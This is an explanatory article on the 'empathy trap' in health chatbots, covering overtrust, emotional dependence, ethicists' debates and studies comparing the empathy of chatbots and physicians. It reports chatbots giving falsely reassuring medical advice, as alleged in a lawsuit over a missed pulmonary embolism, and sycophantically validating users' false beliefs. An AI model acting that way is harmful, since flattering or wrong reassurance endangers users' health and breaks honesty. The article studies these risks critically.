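# Simulated empathy in medical chatbots: overtrust, emotional dependence and the "empathy trap"

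## What the empathy trap is and how it is supposed to work

The empathy trap is an effect that some clinicians and researchers attribute to chatbots that answer health questions in a caring tone. They say the tone leads people to trust the advice more than its accuracy warrants, to rely on the chatbot for comfort until it replaces other help, or both. The concern is mostly about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors. These models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, and they can produce a sympathetic phrase as fluently as a diagnosis.

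Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026 over advice of this kind. On 13 July 2025, according to razomua.media's *ChatGPT told a pastor that "God did not create the body for endless refusals"*, he wrote to ChatGPT about a pain in his groin. ChatGPT likened it to another minor episode in a long history and said it was nothing to worry about. The same day he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to Yarza Navarro-Schär's MIT AgeLab essay *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*. He had earlier asked about dizzy spells. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) describes replies that at first recommended a doctor and later stopped doing so. One called the symptoms "not something dangerous", and another urged him to trust that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." People around him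 were telling him to go to hospital. According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, OpenAI's spokesperson responded that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care".

These are a plaintiff's allegations. Even if they are all true, they don't show that the chatbot's empathy caused the harm. The replies were both warm and wrong, and a curt message that the symptoms were harmless might also have kept Winters at home. To blame the empathy, one has to show that the warm wording had an effect that the wrong answer alone would not have had.

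### Who has used the phrase

Ahmed (2026), in *The "Unsupervised Couch"*, uses "empathy trap" for what can go wrong when psychiatric patients talk to language models without supervision. Ahmed is a psychiatrist at King Abdulaziz University, and her paper appeared in *Genetics and Molecular Research*, an unusual journal for the topic. Her definition varies. In one passage, the trap is a tendency of language models in mental health services to override clinical safeguards and cause foreseeable harm. In another, it is the process by which a vulnerable user experiences a product built for engagement as a genuine relationship. She also writes of an "institutional" empathy trap, in which an organisation has invested too much in its chatbot to listen to complaints.

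One of Ahmed's two main cases fits the idea better than the other. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after ten months of attachment to characters on Character.AI, and his family's lawsuit described a bond with one of them, which is clearly a claim about simulated intimacy. The other case is Tessa, a chatbot deployed by the US National Eating Disorders Association in 2023, which recommended calorie deficits to people with eating disorders. The advice was dangerous, but Ahmed gives no evidence that a caring tone made anyone believe it. The user she quotes saw at once that Tessa was suggesting the habits that had led to her illness.

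Ahmed presents the phrase "empathy trap" as her own description and cites no source where she defines it. McGregor and McGregor had already used it as the title of their 2013 book on antisocial personalities, *The Empathy Trap*. It is unclear from Ahmed's paper who first applied it to chatbots. The Washington Examiner's *Should you trust AI chatbot therapists?* reports on researchers who use a related term, "deceptive empathy", for the use of self-disclosure and phrases like "I hear you" to build rapport, and who list it among the ethical violations of chatbot therapy. Ahmed also borrows the term "automation of intimacy" from Cabrera and colleagues.

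### Empathy, trust and dependence

Simulated empathy is language, voice or expression that makes a chatbot appear to understand and care about a user's feelings. The term applies whether or not the system feels anything. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, call this outward behaviour "artificial empathy" and distinguish it from "computational empathy", the internal processing that detects an emotion and generates a response to it. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader or user judges a reply to be, usually on a rating scale. A stock apology, for example, can be simulated empathy without anyone perceiving it as empathic.

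Psychologists divide human empathy into cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that a language model expresses empathy using learned patterns, without any emotional experience. That rules out affective empathy, but medicine requires little of it. Howcroft and colleagues explain that since the 1950s and 1960s, health care has increasingly taken empathy to mean understanding a patient's feelings without sharing them, and communicating that understanding. Their summary of "therapeutic empathy" also includes checking the understanding with the patient, acting to help, and keeping boundaries. A chatbot that feels nothing therefore doesn't automatically fail the clinical standard, but it may fail to check its understanding or act to help,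 which are the parts that would have mattered to Winters.

Howcroft and colleagues also separate empathy from warmth, which may mean only sounding pleasant. Making a chatbot friendlier in an experiment therefore does not necessarily make it more empathic.

Anthropomorphism and therapeutic misconception are two mistaken beliefs about chatbots that are easily confused. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or care to a machine. Therapeutic misconception is the belief that a chatbot provides the judgement, duty and care of a clinician or therapist. Someone can hold either without the other. For example, a user may be sure that ChatGPT feels nothing and still assume that it is weighing his symptoms as a doctor would. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found therapeutic misconception in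 only two of the 32 conceptual articles it covered, so the idea is less settled than it sounds.

Yarza Navarro-Schär defines trust as a willingness to depend on a system and accept the risk of its errors, in the belief that it is capable and means well. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability justifies, and undertrust is too little, which leads people to pass up good help. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the advice. *But it sounded confident*, an experimental paper on medical chatbots, describes the practical aim as having users who are confident enough to consider a suggestion and critical enough to verify it.

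Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or reassurance in a way that is hard to give up and crowds out other support or care. Frequent use alone does not count as dependence. For example, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, describes a participant who became distressed when his Replika companion answered out of character after he had described problems with his wife. Another participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

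### Three kinds of chatbot, and how many people use them for health

Purpose-built medical chatbots answer health questions, often with clinicians involved. Two examples from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) are Counsel Health, whose software makes a first assessment and passes cases that need review to a clinician, and Care Connect, a Massachusetts General Hospital app for patients who have no primary care doctor. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on any subject, including health. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer a relationship with an artificial character and give medical advice only incidentally. These categories are becoming less distinct. According to Digital Watch's *Yale expert warns against overtrusting AI health chatbots*, ChatGPT and Claude both now have dedicated consumer health services, and more than 40 million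 people a day consult ChatGPT about health.

A finding about one kind of chatbot does not automatically apply to another. Diel and colleagues point out that reviews of the benefits of mental health chatbots mostly cover supervised tools under research conditions, while much of the reported harm comes from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. Evidence that a supervised product is safe does not show that ChatGPT is safe for someone typing in symptoms alone, and a finding about romantic attachment to a Replika character may not apply to a hospital's triage app.

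The best recent figures on health use come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% use AI chatbots for any purpose. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of adults use them for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% because the information costs little or nothing, and 18% to ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing. Health use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over.

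Fifteen percent of adults use a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is the figure closest to the Winters case. They make up more than four in ten of those who use chatbots for health, and for them a falsely reassuring answer can mean that no professional ever sees the problem. Among health users, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% call it unhelpful. But these ratings measure satisfaction, and a person who has just received a comforting wrong answer would probably give a high one.

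### From caring language to wrong advice

Overtrust can develop within a single conversation. It begins when caring language suggests goodwill. "That must be frightening", for example, contains no medical information but implies that someone is on the user's side. Shaili Gupta, a Yale clinician whose warnings Digital Watch summarises, thinks even the pronouns "I" and "you" contribute, because they make a chatbot feel more like an authoritative voice than an information tool.

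*Feeling Machines* (2025), a paper on the ethics of emotional AI, describes users who take soothing replies as evidence of real empathy or insight and so overestimate what the system can do. Inferring competence from sympathy is reasonable enough with human doctors, since a doctor who has noticed a patient's fear has probably been listening to the symptoms too. But a language model can write a sympathetic reply whether or not its medical advice is good.

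A user who believes the system is competent has less reason to check its answers. Drawing on research with robots, Yarza Navarro-Schär writes that people who overtrust a system examine its answers less critically and adopt them almost unfiltered. They therefore follow advice even when it is wrong. If they are wrongly told to wait, they do nothing while the illness progresses.

An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar is relevant to part of this sequence. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information. Those who used a more conversational version found the information more credible, and trust fell only among people who clicked to verify it. But a chatbot can be conversational without being empathic, so its fluency and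 confidence could explain why people believed it, rather than empathy. Sundar's own explanation is that the answers seem tailored to the person's exact question, which doesn't require sympathy. Gupta's list of danger signs, chatbots that are "too competent, too cogent, or too concrete", doesn't include warmth either.

The first step also fails for some people. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a survey of caregivers who judged a medical chatbot's replies about children's infections, found 18 who rejected empathetic language from AI outright. They saw it as performative or manipulative and found the chatbot less credible for using it, a reaction that an average across all users can hide.

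### How to measure overtrust

The most direct measure is wrong-advice acceptance, the share of incorrect advice that users believe or say they would follow. It is most informative when compared with the same rate for correct advice. For example, researchers could measure both rates by showing people the same right and wrong answers in a neutral tone and in a warm one.

| Invented figures | Neutral tone | Warm tone | Change |
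|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 75% | 85% | +10 points |
| Wrong advice accepted | 25% | 40% | +15 points |
| Gap between the two | 50 points | 45 points | −5 points |

The warm tone has raised trust in both right and wrong answers, but more in the wrong ones, so people are now slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. They already accepted a quarter of the wrong answers when the tone was neutral, so only the additional 15 percentage points are due to the warmth.

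Now suppose the warm tone had raised acceptance of right advice to 85% and left acceptance of wrong advice at 25%. A questionnaire asking "how much do you trust this chatbot?" could show the same rise as before, yet users would be making better decisions. Higher trust alone therefore does not prove overtrust. Users may have trusted the chatbot too little at first, and the warmer tone may have brought their trust closer to the level its accuracy justifies. A study that shows participants only wrong answers can be used to detect whether they believe false advice, but not whether they would have gained as much from believing correct advice.

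Whether the warm version in the table does more harm than good depends on how often the chatbot errs and how harmful the errors are. Suppose it gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The warm tone leads people to accept 90 more right answers (10% of 900) and 15 more wrong ones (15% of 100). It therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer does, on average, more than six times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. A missed embolism easily exceeds that ratio, but advice about a mild cold is very unlikely to.

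### From comfort to dependence

Dependence can develop even when the chatbot's answers are correct. It starts with the relief a person in distress feels at getting an attentive reply, however often they ask. Maurich Novelli and colleagues list constant availability, low cost and an apparent absence of judgement among the reasons people come back, and they think this can happen even to people who use a chatbot mainly for practical tasks. For example, someone who asks a worried question about a test result may end up asking for reassurance every night.

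In the next step, repeated use leads to dependence. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe an unequal exchange in which the user confides in a system that responds but is neither vulnerable nor accountable. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy, may strengthen the dependence by sparing the user any disagreement. Ahmed gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which seeking reassurance is itself a compulsion and standard treatment withholds reassurance. A chatbot that tells such a patient that an intrusive thought is harmless may be correct, but according to Ahmed it still reinforces the disorder, because the relief teaches the patient to ask again.

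Finally, the chatbot displaces or delays human care. In a Columbia Magazine interview about students' use of ChatGPT, Holder does not strongly object to someone asking it how to settle a quarrel with a roommate. She worries about people who turn to it so often that it replaces other support, which she calls an easy trap to fall into.

Overtrust and emotional dependence may reinforce each other. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial of a general-purpose chatbot, found that participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The trial measured trust at the end too, so the association cannot show which came first.

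Displacement is the hardest step to establish because it requires knowing what the person would have done otherwise. In a Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 27% of recent users of AI for health information said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they were unable to pay for one. The second group may not have seen a doctor anyway. Ahmed, despite her alarm, writes of psychiatric patients that "they are choosing LLMs over nothing". Americans in general have not stopped consulting professionals either. In a poll by the health research group KFF, described in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), about eight in ten had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with three in ten who had asked an AI tool. Some people may still have seen a doctor later than they should have, which these totals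 would not show.

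## What clinicians and ethicists have argued

Much of the commentary on chatbot empathy responds to one study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). In it, health professionals rated a chatbot's answers to 195 patient questions from a social media forum as more empathetic than physicians' answers. Critics of simulated empathy say that it deceives patients, harms them, and is an inferior substitute for a clinician's attention. They often make these three objections together, but each needs different support.

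A woman waiting for biopsy results might tell a chatbot that she can't sleep, and it might answer, "I'm so sorry you're going through this." One objection is that the reply is deceptive because nobody is sorry. Another is that it is harmful because she may believe the chatbot's next wrong answer or stop ringing her sister. A third is that a nurse would have given her something the software can't, even if she knows she is talking to software, its advice is sound and she sleeps better afterwards.

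The term "empathy trap" refers only to the claim that simulated empathy harms users, which depends entirely on evidence. The claim that it deceives them depends on evidence about what users believe and on the moral judgement that misleading people is wrong even when it does not harm them. The claim that it is inferior to human empathy depends mainly on what one thinks medical care is for. A trial in which patients did well with a chatbot would be strong evidence against the claim of harm but would hardly weaken the claim of inferiority.

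An essay can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and clinical experience can show that something happens and suggest why, but neither can show how often it happens or what the same people would have done without the chatbot. Clinicians also see an unrepresentative group, since people whom a chatbot calms have no reason to make an appointment about it. In *Warning*, an article in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Frances (2025) admits that his opinions rest mostly on "intuition and experience, not facts". *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a scoping review, found that 29 of 101 articles raised concerns about empathy or the lack of humanness, but this count measures how common the worry is among ethicists, not how often patients are harmed.

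### Deception

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that simulated empathy deceives users. According to Harvard's *'If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring'*, an account of a panel on chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, she said that empathy as a design feature lulls users into thinking a chatbot understands them and has their best interests at heart, when in fact "there's no one who cares about you." Her argument assumes that the software cares about nobody, that its wording makes users think it cares about them, and that companies choose this wording because it boosts engagement. If all three are true, companies profit from a false belief they have encouraged, which is wrong whether or not users suffer for it.

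Few commentators claim that the software cares about anyone, but it is less clear whether users believe it does. Frances writes that users of therapy chatbots consistently describe them as empathic and as really caring about them. He also recalls ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist by asking open-ended questions about whatever the user had just typed. Users gushed about its empathy even though it was mechanical and repetitive. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was horrified and spent the rest of his life warning people about chatbots. But people can call a chatbot caring without meaning it literally. In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) compare chatbots to television characters, who engage viewers even though the viewers know they are fictional.

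Inzlicht and colleagues, three psychologists and a philosopher, defend empathic AI but concede that deploying it is dishonest and manipulative unless users know that its sympathy comes from something that, by most intuitions, has no real emotions. It isn't obvious how much disclosure this requires. Linda, a chatbot made by Hippocratic AI, phones patients who have left hospital after treatment for heart failure. Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, transcribes a demonstration call to an actor, in which Linda introduces itself as an "AI chronic care manager" and soon afterwards says, "I'm relieved you're back home." The introduction doesn't make the claim of relief true, but it does make the patient less likely to take it literally.

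Companies have a reason to prefer less disclosure, because a chatbot's replies seem less empathetic when they are labeled honestly. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, an experiment with written replies to patients' questions, participants perceived the most empathy in replies that a chatbot had written but the researchers had attributed to a physician. The experiment doesn't show that people who are misled about the author go on to accept worse advice.

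Disclosure may also fail to protect people. *The Only Listener in the Room* (Dinerstein, 2026) discusses health chatbot users interviewed by the *New York Times*, many of whom were fully aware that the dialogue was an illusion. Dinerstein, a former vascular surgeon, thinks they suspend disbelief as people do at the cinema, and that the illusion still reinforces unwarranted trust. If he is right, nobody has deceived these users, and the complaint has to be that warm wording sways them despite what they know. That is a claim about harm, and it would need experimental evidence.

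Véliz also said that chatbots are "not truth tracking" and will say whatever people prefer. The second claim describes sycophancy, which researchers can test. The first doesn't prove that chatbots are inaccurate, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either and can still be accurate. Similarly, a system can give good advice without caring about its user, and caring doesn't guarantee good advice. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor on the same panel, said that chatbots had greatly improved in accuracy, especially in medical diagnostics.

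### An inferior substitute

Kreitmair, a bioethicist, is concerned less with what patients believe than with their lack of *recognition*, which she argues a chatbot cannot give. She takes the term from Hegel and uses it to mean treating another person as a subject whose reasons count, not as an object. In her invented example, Mrs Miller, who is 63 and has had chest pains and two fainting spells, asks her cardiologist to postpone a test so that she can fly to California, where her son has a new baby. Recognition does not require the cardiologist to agree. She gives Mrs Miller her full attention, asks about the son and takes the reason seriously, but still advises her not to wait.

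The argument runs as follows:

1. Patients are justified in expecting recognition in most clinical encounters, and an encounter of that kind is not a good one without it.
2. Recognition must be voluntary and mutual, and only something capable of consciousness can give it.
3. A chatbot doesn't choose what it expresses, isn't conscious, and has no moral standing that a patient could recognise in return.
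4. Most encounters between patients and chatbots are therefore not good ones, even if the patient is pleased and takes the medication.

Kreitmair argues that a chatbot cannot understand a patient's perspective without consciousness, because doing so means imagining oneself in the patient's place. Even if people sometimes imagine things unconsciously, she thinks they can do so only because they were first able to do it consciously. This may be true of children, but it is a guess about everything else. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, are also sceptical of chatbot therapists, but they accept that AI simulates this kind of understanding to a considerable extent and has equalled or beaten people on various tests of inferring mental states. Whether a chatbot has cognitive empathy therefore depends on whether the term refers to a skill or an experience, which test scores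 cannot settle.

Kreitmair's argument doesn't need this step, because mutuality is enough to support it. Screaming insults at Linda wrongs nobody, unlike screaming them at a nurse. Only someone who thinks present chatbots might be conscious would object, a view Kreitmair dismisses in a footnote as implausible.

The first premise is easier to dispute. Some patients say they prefer chatbots, often because they feel less judged. Kreitmair replies that a counsellor's acceptance is valuable only because the counsellor could have disapproved, and that a chatbot can't accept anyone because it can't disapprove. This argument is persuasive for counselling, where acceptance is part of the treatment, but much less so for a man who needs to ask about a rash on his penis. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant preferred to keep some matters from human doctors for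 fear of their judgement. Such a person first needs to ask the question, whether or not acceptance follows.

Kreitmair makes exceptions for chatbots that book appointments, because nobody is entitled to recognition from a booking system, and for those that answer factual medical questions without a human face or personality. She takes no position on patients with dementia, who may be unable to take part in mutual recognition. Her argument would apply equally to a chatbot that never made a mistake. She also observes that developers copy the outward signs of recognition because they know patients expect it. This is relevant to the empathy trap because a patient who gets those signs may assume that the rest of a clinician's care comes with them, an assumption known as the therapeutic misconception.

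Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) made the objection more briefly in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* published soon after the 2023 study. They argued that empathy takes more than syntactic skill, and that a chatbot which has learned to produce empathetic sentences does not feel, share or even comprehend a patient's emotions. They also questioned the comparison with physicians, because the physicians were writing in the offhand style of Reddit and the chatbot was not. Telling the chatbot to write like a Reddit user might have made the comparison fairer. The journal also published a second letter under the same title, by Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023), and a reply to critics from Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023).

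The two sides disagreed less than the letters' title, which includes "Why Medicine Still Needs Humans", suggests. Vannacci and colleagues note that the study had already acknowledged the forum's possible influence, and they agree with the researchers that chatbots could be of substantial use in medicine. They propose that chatbots help clinicians draft replies, and suggest that doctors might learn empathy from other humans "through a machine's mediation". *Outsourcing empathy*, by the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos, describes a randomised trial that gives this idea some support. People wrote replies to existing posts from a peer-support website, and those who had an AI coach wrote more empathic replies than those who had only the basic training. The trial measured how empathic the replies were, and a human still wrote each one, so it doesn't show that patients would do as well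 with the coach alone.

In the later *Empathy in the Age of AI*, Lantos divides empathy into four components: feeling something of what the patient feels, understanding the patient's perspective, expressing that understanding, and letting the patient's own idea of their suffering change how one responds, which he calls moral empathy. A person can have any one of these without the others, and he thinks a well-trained language model has fluent expression but no moral empathy. Standard empathy ratings mostly measure expression, so a chatbot can outscore doctors without having moral empathy. Doctors can also score well through expression alone. Lantos cites the writer Leslie Jamison, who played patients in medical students' examinations and found that the marking scheme rewarded stock phrases that felt to her worse than nothing.

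Health professionals who had not asked the questions rated the replies in the 2023 study. Lantos and Harvard's account of the panel both wrongly say that patients did. Inzlicht and colleagues build their defence on this difference between raters and recipients. They decline to debate whether a machine can be empathic. Instead, they propose asking the people who receive the sympathy whether they feel listened to, understood and cared for, and finding out when it improves their well-being and when it detracts from it. They add that ChatGPT doesn't tire of sympathising, avoid strangers or favour its own group. They base this on their own informal trials, which used a few prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments and are weak evidence about chatbots in general.

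If applied carelessly, the recipient-first standard would approve what critics worry about, because a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly told not to worry may feel thoroughly understood until the symptoms get worse. Researchers can guard against this by asking about well-being as well as feelings, but only if they follow patients long enough to see the effects of the advice. The standard is still a fair challenge to Kreitmair. If patients feel understood, recover just as well and would choose the chatbot again, she has to explain what they have lost, and her answer would be about the kind of relationship medicine ought to be.

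Lantos's experience as a patient complicates his position. In *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, Lantos (2026) describes wearing a heart monitor that detected repeated runs of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Several cardiologists offered him options without making clear which was right for him. He then asked ChatGPT to explain his prognosis once as an optimist and once as a pessimist. The optimistic answer was that many patients like him live for decades with treatment, and the pessimistic one was that his odds of surviving ten years were substantially lower than average. The doctors treated his condition, but he found ChatGPT more helpful for understanding it.

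Explanation, time and the chance to ask again helped Lantos, and he hardly mentions sympathy. As a physician, he could also tell when an answer made no sense, and he thought to ask for the pessimist's view. A frightened patient without medical training might ask only for the optimist's view and get a fluent, considerate but one-sided account. Still, his experience weakens the objection that shared decision-making becomes impossible when only one party to the conversation is an agent, because he made his decisions with his doctors and was better prepared to do so after talking to the chatbot.

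### How the harm might come about

Yirmiya and Fonagy offer the most detailed explanation of why feeling understood might make people gullible. Their explanation is based on epistemic trust, a willingness to learn from what another person says because that person seems authentic and reliable. People are normally wary of new information about themselves. When someone shows that they have understood their story, they take it as a sign of good intentions and become less wary, so what that person says next can change their minds. Yirmiya and Fonagy call this an "epistemic super-highway". It is useful in psychotherapy because it is how patients come to accept an unwelcome interpretation and try it out in the rest of their lives.

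Signs of understanding used to be hard to fake, since understanding someone took effort, and a person who made the effort probably cared. A language model produces the same signs easily. Yirmiya and Fonagy call the result pseudo-empathy and warn of "excessive credulity" in people who respond to it as they would to a human being. They fear that users will treat a chatbot's statements as they treat a calculator's results. They also say that AI can't foster authentic epistemic trust. This is compatible with their warning if the warning is about the trust users feel and the claim is about the trust the system deserves, with overtrust being the difference between the two.

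Yirmiya and Fonagy expect the danger to be greatest for people who have suffered trauma or early neglect, who can be deeply mistrustful at some times and too credulous at others. The studies they cite give only partial support. In one, priming people to see an AI as benevolent increased their trust in it, as the theory predicts. But lonelier users tended to trust AI less, and of two studies of people with anxious attachment, one found they were keener to use a chatbot for counselling and the other found they trusted AI less. The theory has only preliminary support from recordings of human therapy. It is best read as a prediction that a warm manner will make wrong advice more believable, especially to people with a history of trauma. Yirmiya and Fonagy also think it would be unethical to ignore the possible benefits, and they leave open whether simulated understanding is enough for psychological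 growth.

Frances makes a different prediction, that the people at risk are the severely ill. He expected little from chatbots, having found ELIZA dim-witted in the 1960s, but he judged the recent therapy sessions he reviewed all good and some brilliant. In Frances and Radomisli (2026), *Reactions to the Brave New World of Chatbots*, he says he has read hundreds of sessions and that chatbots at their best are as good as he is with people who have mild symptoms or everyday problems, but make dangerous mistakes with severely ill patients. He attributes both results to chatbots' tendency to engage and validate, which helps someone who is anxious about a new job but can be disastrous for someone with psychosis, mania, an eating disorder or thoughts of suicide. He adds that warnings about these limits won't stop such people from using chatbots.

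Frances is experienced enough as a psychiatrist to judge whether a reply is good technique, but a transcript doesn't show whether the patient got better. His complaint that companies don't test chatbots in rigorous trials is too sweeping, since he cites a randomised trial of one himself. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite a national randomised trial in which a chatbot fine-tuned by experts reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. That is evidence for a specialised product, not for ChatGPT. If Frances is right about validation, though, an average benefit could hide harm to a few very ill participants, and many trials would be too small to detect it.

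In the worst cases Frances describes, the chatbot validates a user's false belief. This is sycophancy, and empathy is probably not the cause, since a chatbot could validate the belief in a flat, businesslike tone. A therapist can sympathize with a patient's terror of being followed without agreeing that anyone is following him. An experiment would have to vary warmth and agreement separately to find out which one causes the harm.

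Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour are more worried about dependence than about bad advice. According to BMJ Group, their feature in the Christmas 2025 issue of *The BMJ* warns that a generation may be learning to form emotional bonds with entities that lack human-like empathy and care. They cite a study in which a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction and one in ten found the conversations more satisfying than those with people. The feature also covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, which those figures do not, and teenagers can find conversations satisfying without being dependent on them. *The BMJ* did not send the feature for external peer review, and BMJ Group labels it opinion.

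Shelmerdine and Nour propose that clinicians consider problematic chatbot use as a possible risk factor when they assess someone whose mental state is disturbed. They suggest starting with a gentle question about such use, particularly around holidays, when vulnerable people are most at risk. If the answer is worrying, the clinician then asks more directly about compulsive use, dependency and emotional attachment.

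Asking takes a few minutes and may bring out something a patient is embarrassed to volunteer. But these questions would detect only emotional dependence. Scott Winters, the pastor who alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of worrying about a pulmonary embolism, might have answered no to all of them. To detect overtrust, a clinician would also have to ask what medical advice a chatbot has given and whether the patient has acted on it. Nobody yet knows how well such questions distinguish harmful use from heavy use, and Shelmerdine and Nour call for research on how common the risks are and how clinicians should assess them.

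Other commentators worry about how chatbots' easy sympathy affects people's relationships with each other. Véliz thinks it is healthy for people to see from a friend's face that they are being boring, and the Harvard panel agreed that users may come to hold everyone to the "infinitely patient and sycophantic standards" of chatbots. Inzlicht and colleagues concede that people who get used to a chatbot's inexhaustible sympathy may find human sympathy disappointing and so end up lonelier. One of the four, Paul Bloom, suggests in a later essay, *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they don't recognise, and that they may not like what they become without it. These effects would take years to appear and would be very hard to separate from other changes over that time, so for now they are conjectures.

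### A chatbot or nobody

All of these objections compare the chatbot with a good clinician who has time to talk. For many patients, Dinerstein writes, the choice is "between a chatbot and no one at all." He quotes the patient advocate Dave deBronkart, who thinks the relevant question is whether a chatbot is better than having nowhere else to turn. Dinerstein also cites an analysis of 1.1 million online reviews of American health facilities, in which most complaints were about unreturned calls, unanswered questions and billing, and few were about medical mistakes. People who write angry reviews are not a representative sample of patients, but they complain about things a chatbot does well, since it answers at once and at length.

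The argument has two empirical premises. The first is that the patient would otherwise have nobody, which is true of only some people. In the Gallup survey, more users had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit than had been unable to pay. The second is that a chatbot is better than nothing, which depends on the advice it gives. For a person with chest pain who is undecided about going to hospital, false reassurance is worse than no advice, because a person who gets no advice stays worried.

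Even if both premises hold, they justify giving people a chatbot, but not necessarily an empathetic one. Kreitmair's plain question-answering program would also be better than nobody. Defenders of the empathy must also show that it helps, for instance that people tell a sympathetic chatbot about symptoms they would keep from a neutral one, or keep using it long enough to get a useful answer. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents than to humans because they were less afraid of being judged. But that effect comes from talking to a machine, so a neutral chatbot might produce it too.

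Kreitmair replies that staff shortages don't oblige a health system to provide inadequate encounters, and that there may be other ways to relieve the shortages, perhaps with the help of AI. This doesn't help someone who is alone and frightened tonight, but it is a much better answer to a hospital. Hippocratic AI's chatbots cost less than nine dollars an hour, and a hospital that buys them instead of hiring nurses helps create the shortage used to justify them. Zittrain called the medical chatbot "the poor man's version" of human contact and compared it to antibiotics, which may help each person who takes them but still cause a problem for everyone when overused.

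Maurich Novelli and colleagues expect cheap chatbots to widen the gap between people who can pay for human support and people who can't. They still think a chatbot could help people who are lonely or mildly distressed until someone accountable can support them. Véliz also thinks patients lose accountability when a chatbot takes charge, since it becomes much harder to hold anyone responsible for a faulty diagnosis. Patients with no doctor are most at risk, because nobody else is in a position to notice the mistake.

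## Studies that rate the empathy of chatbot and physician replies

Researchers who compare the empathy of chatbots and clinicians mostly use the same design. They take questions patients have written, get one reply from a clinician and one from a chatbot, and ask people to score the replies without knowing who wrote them. The scores measure perceived empathy, so they don't depend on whether a chatbot can really empathise. Almost all the studies test general-purpose chatbots, usually ChatGPT, rather than medical products or companion chatbots.

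A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues served as a model for later studies. They randomly selected 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are professionals. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they entered each question into a new ChatGPT session. For each question, three of five health professionals read the physician's and ChatGPT's replies, chose the better one, and scored each from 1 to 5 for quality and for "empathy or bedside manner".

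The evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies. The average empathy scores were 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the physicians. More than half of the chatbot's replies were rated below empathetic, so the first percentage is almost ten times the second largely because so few of the physicians' replies were rated empathetic.

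One person asked whether a splash of bleach in the eye could cause blindness. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot's reply opened with one sentence of sympathy about the accident, and nearly everything after that was instructions. It explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that needed a doctor, and added that blindness was unlikely. The chatbot's reply scored 4.67 for empathy, and the physician's scored 2.33.

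### The pooled results

Other researchers soon repeated the comparison with different questions and clinicians. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans, and both exceptions involved dermatologists. The 13 studies whose results could be pooled all tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and together they gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

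A standardised mean difference is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. A value of 0.87 is large, and means that if someone picked a chatbot reply and a human reply at random, the chatbot's would be rated more empathetic about 73% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues equate it to roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

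The results behind the average also varied widely, from a huge advantage for the chatbot to a large one for the doctors. Chance explains very little of this variation.

| Questions | Human comparison | Standardised difference (positive favours chatbot) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' complaints | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
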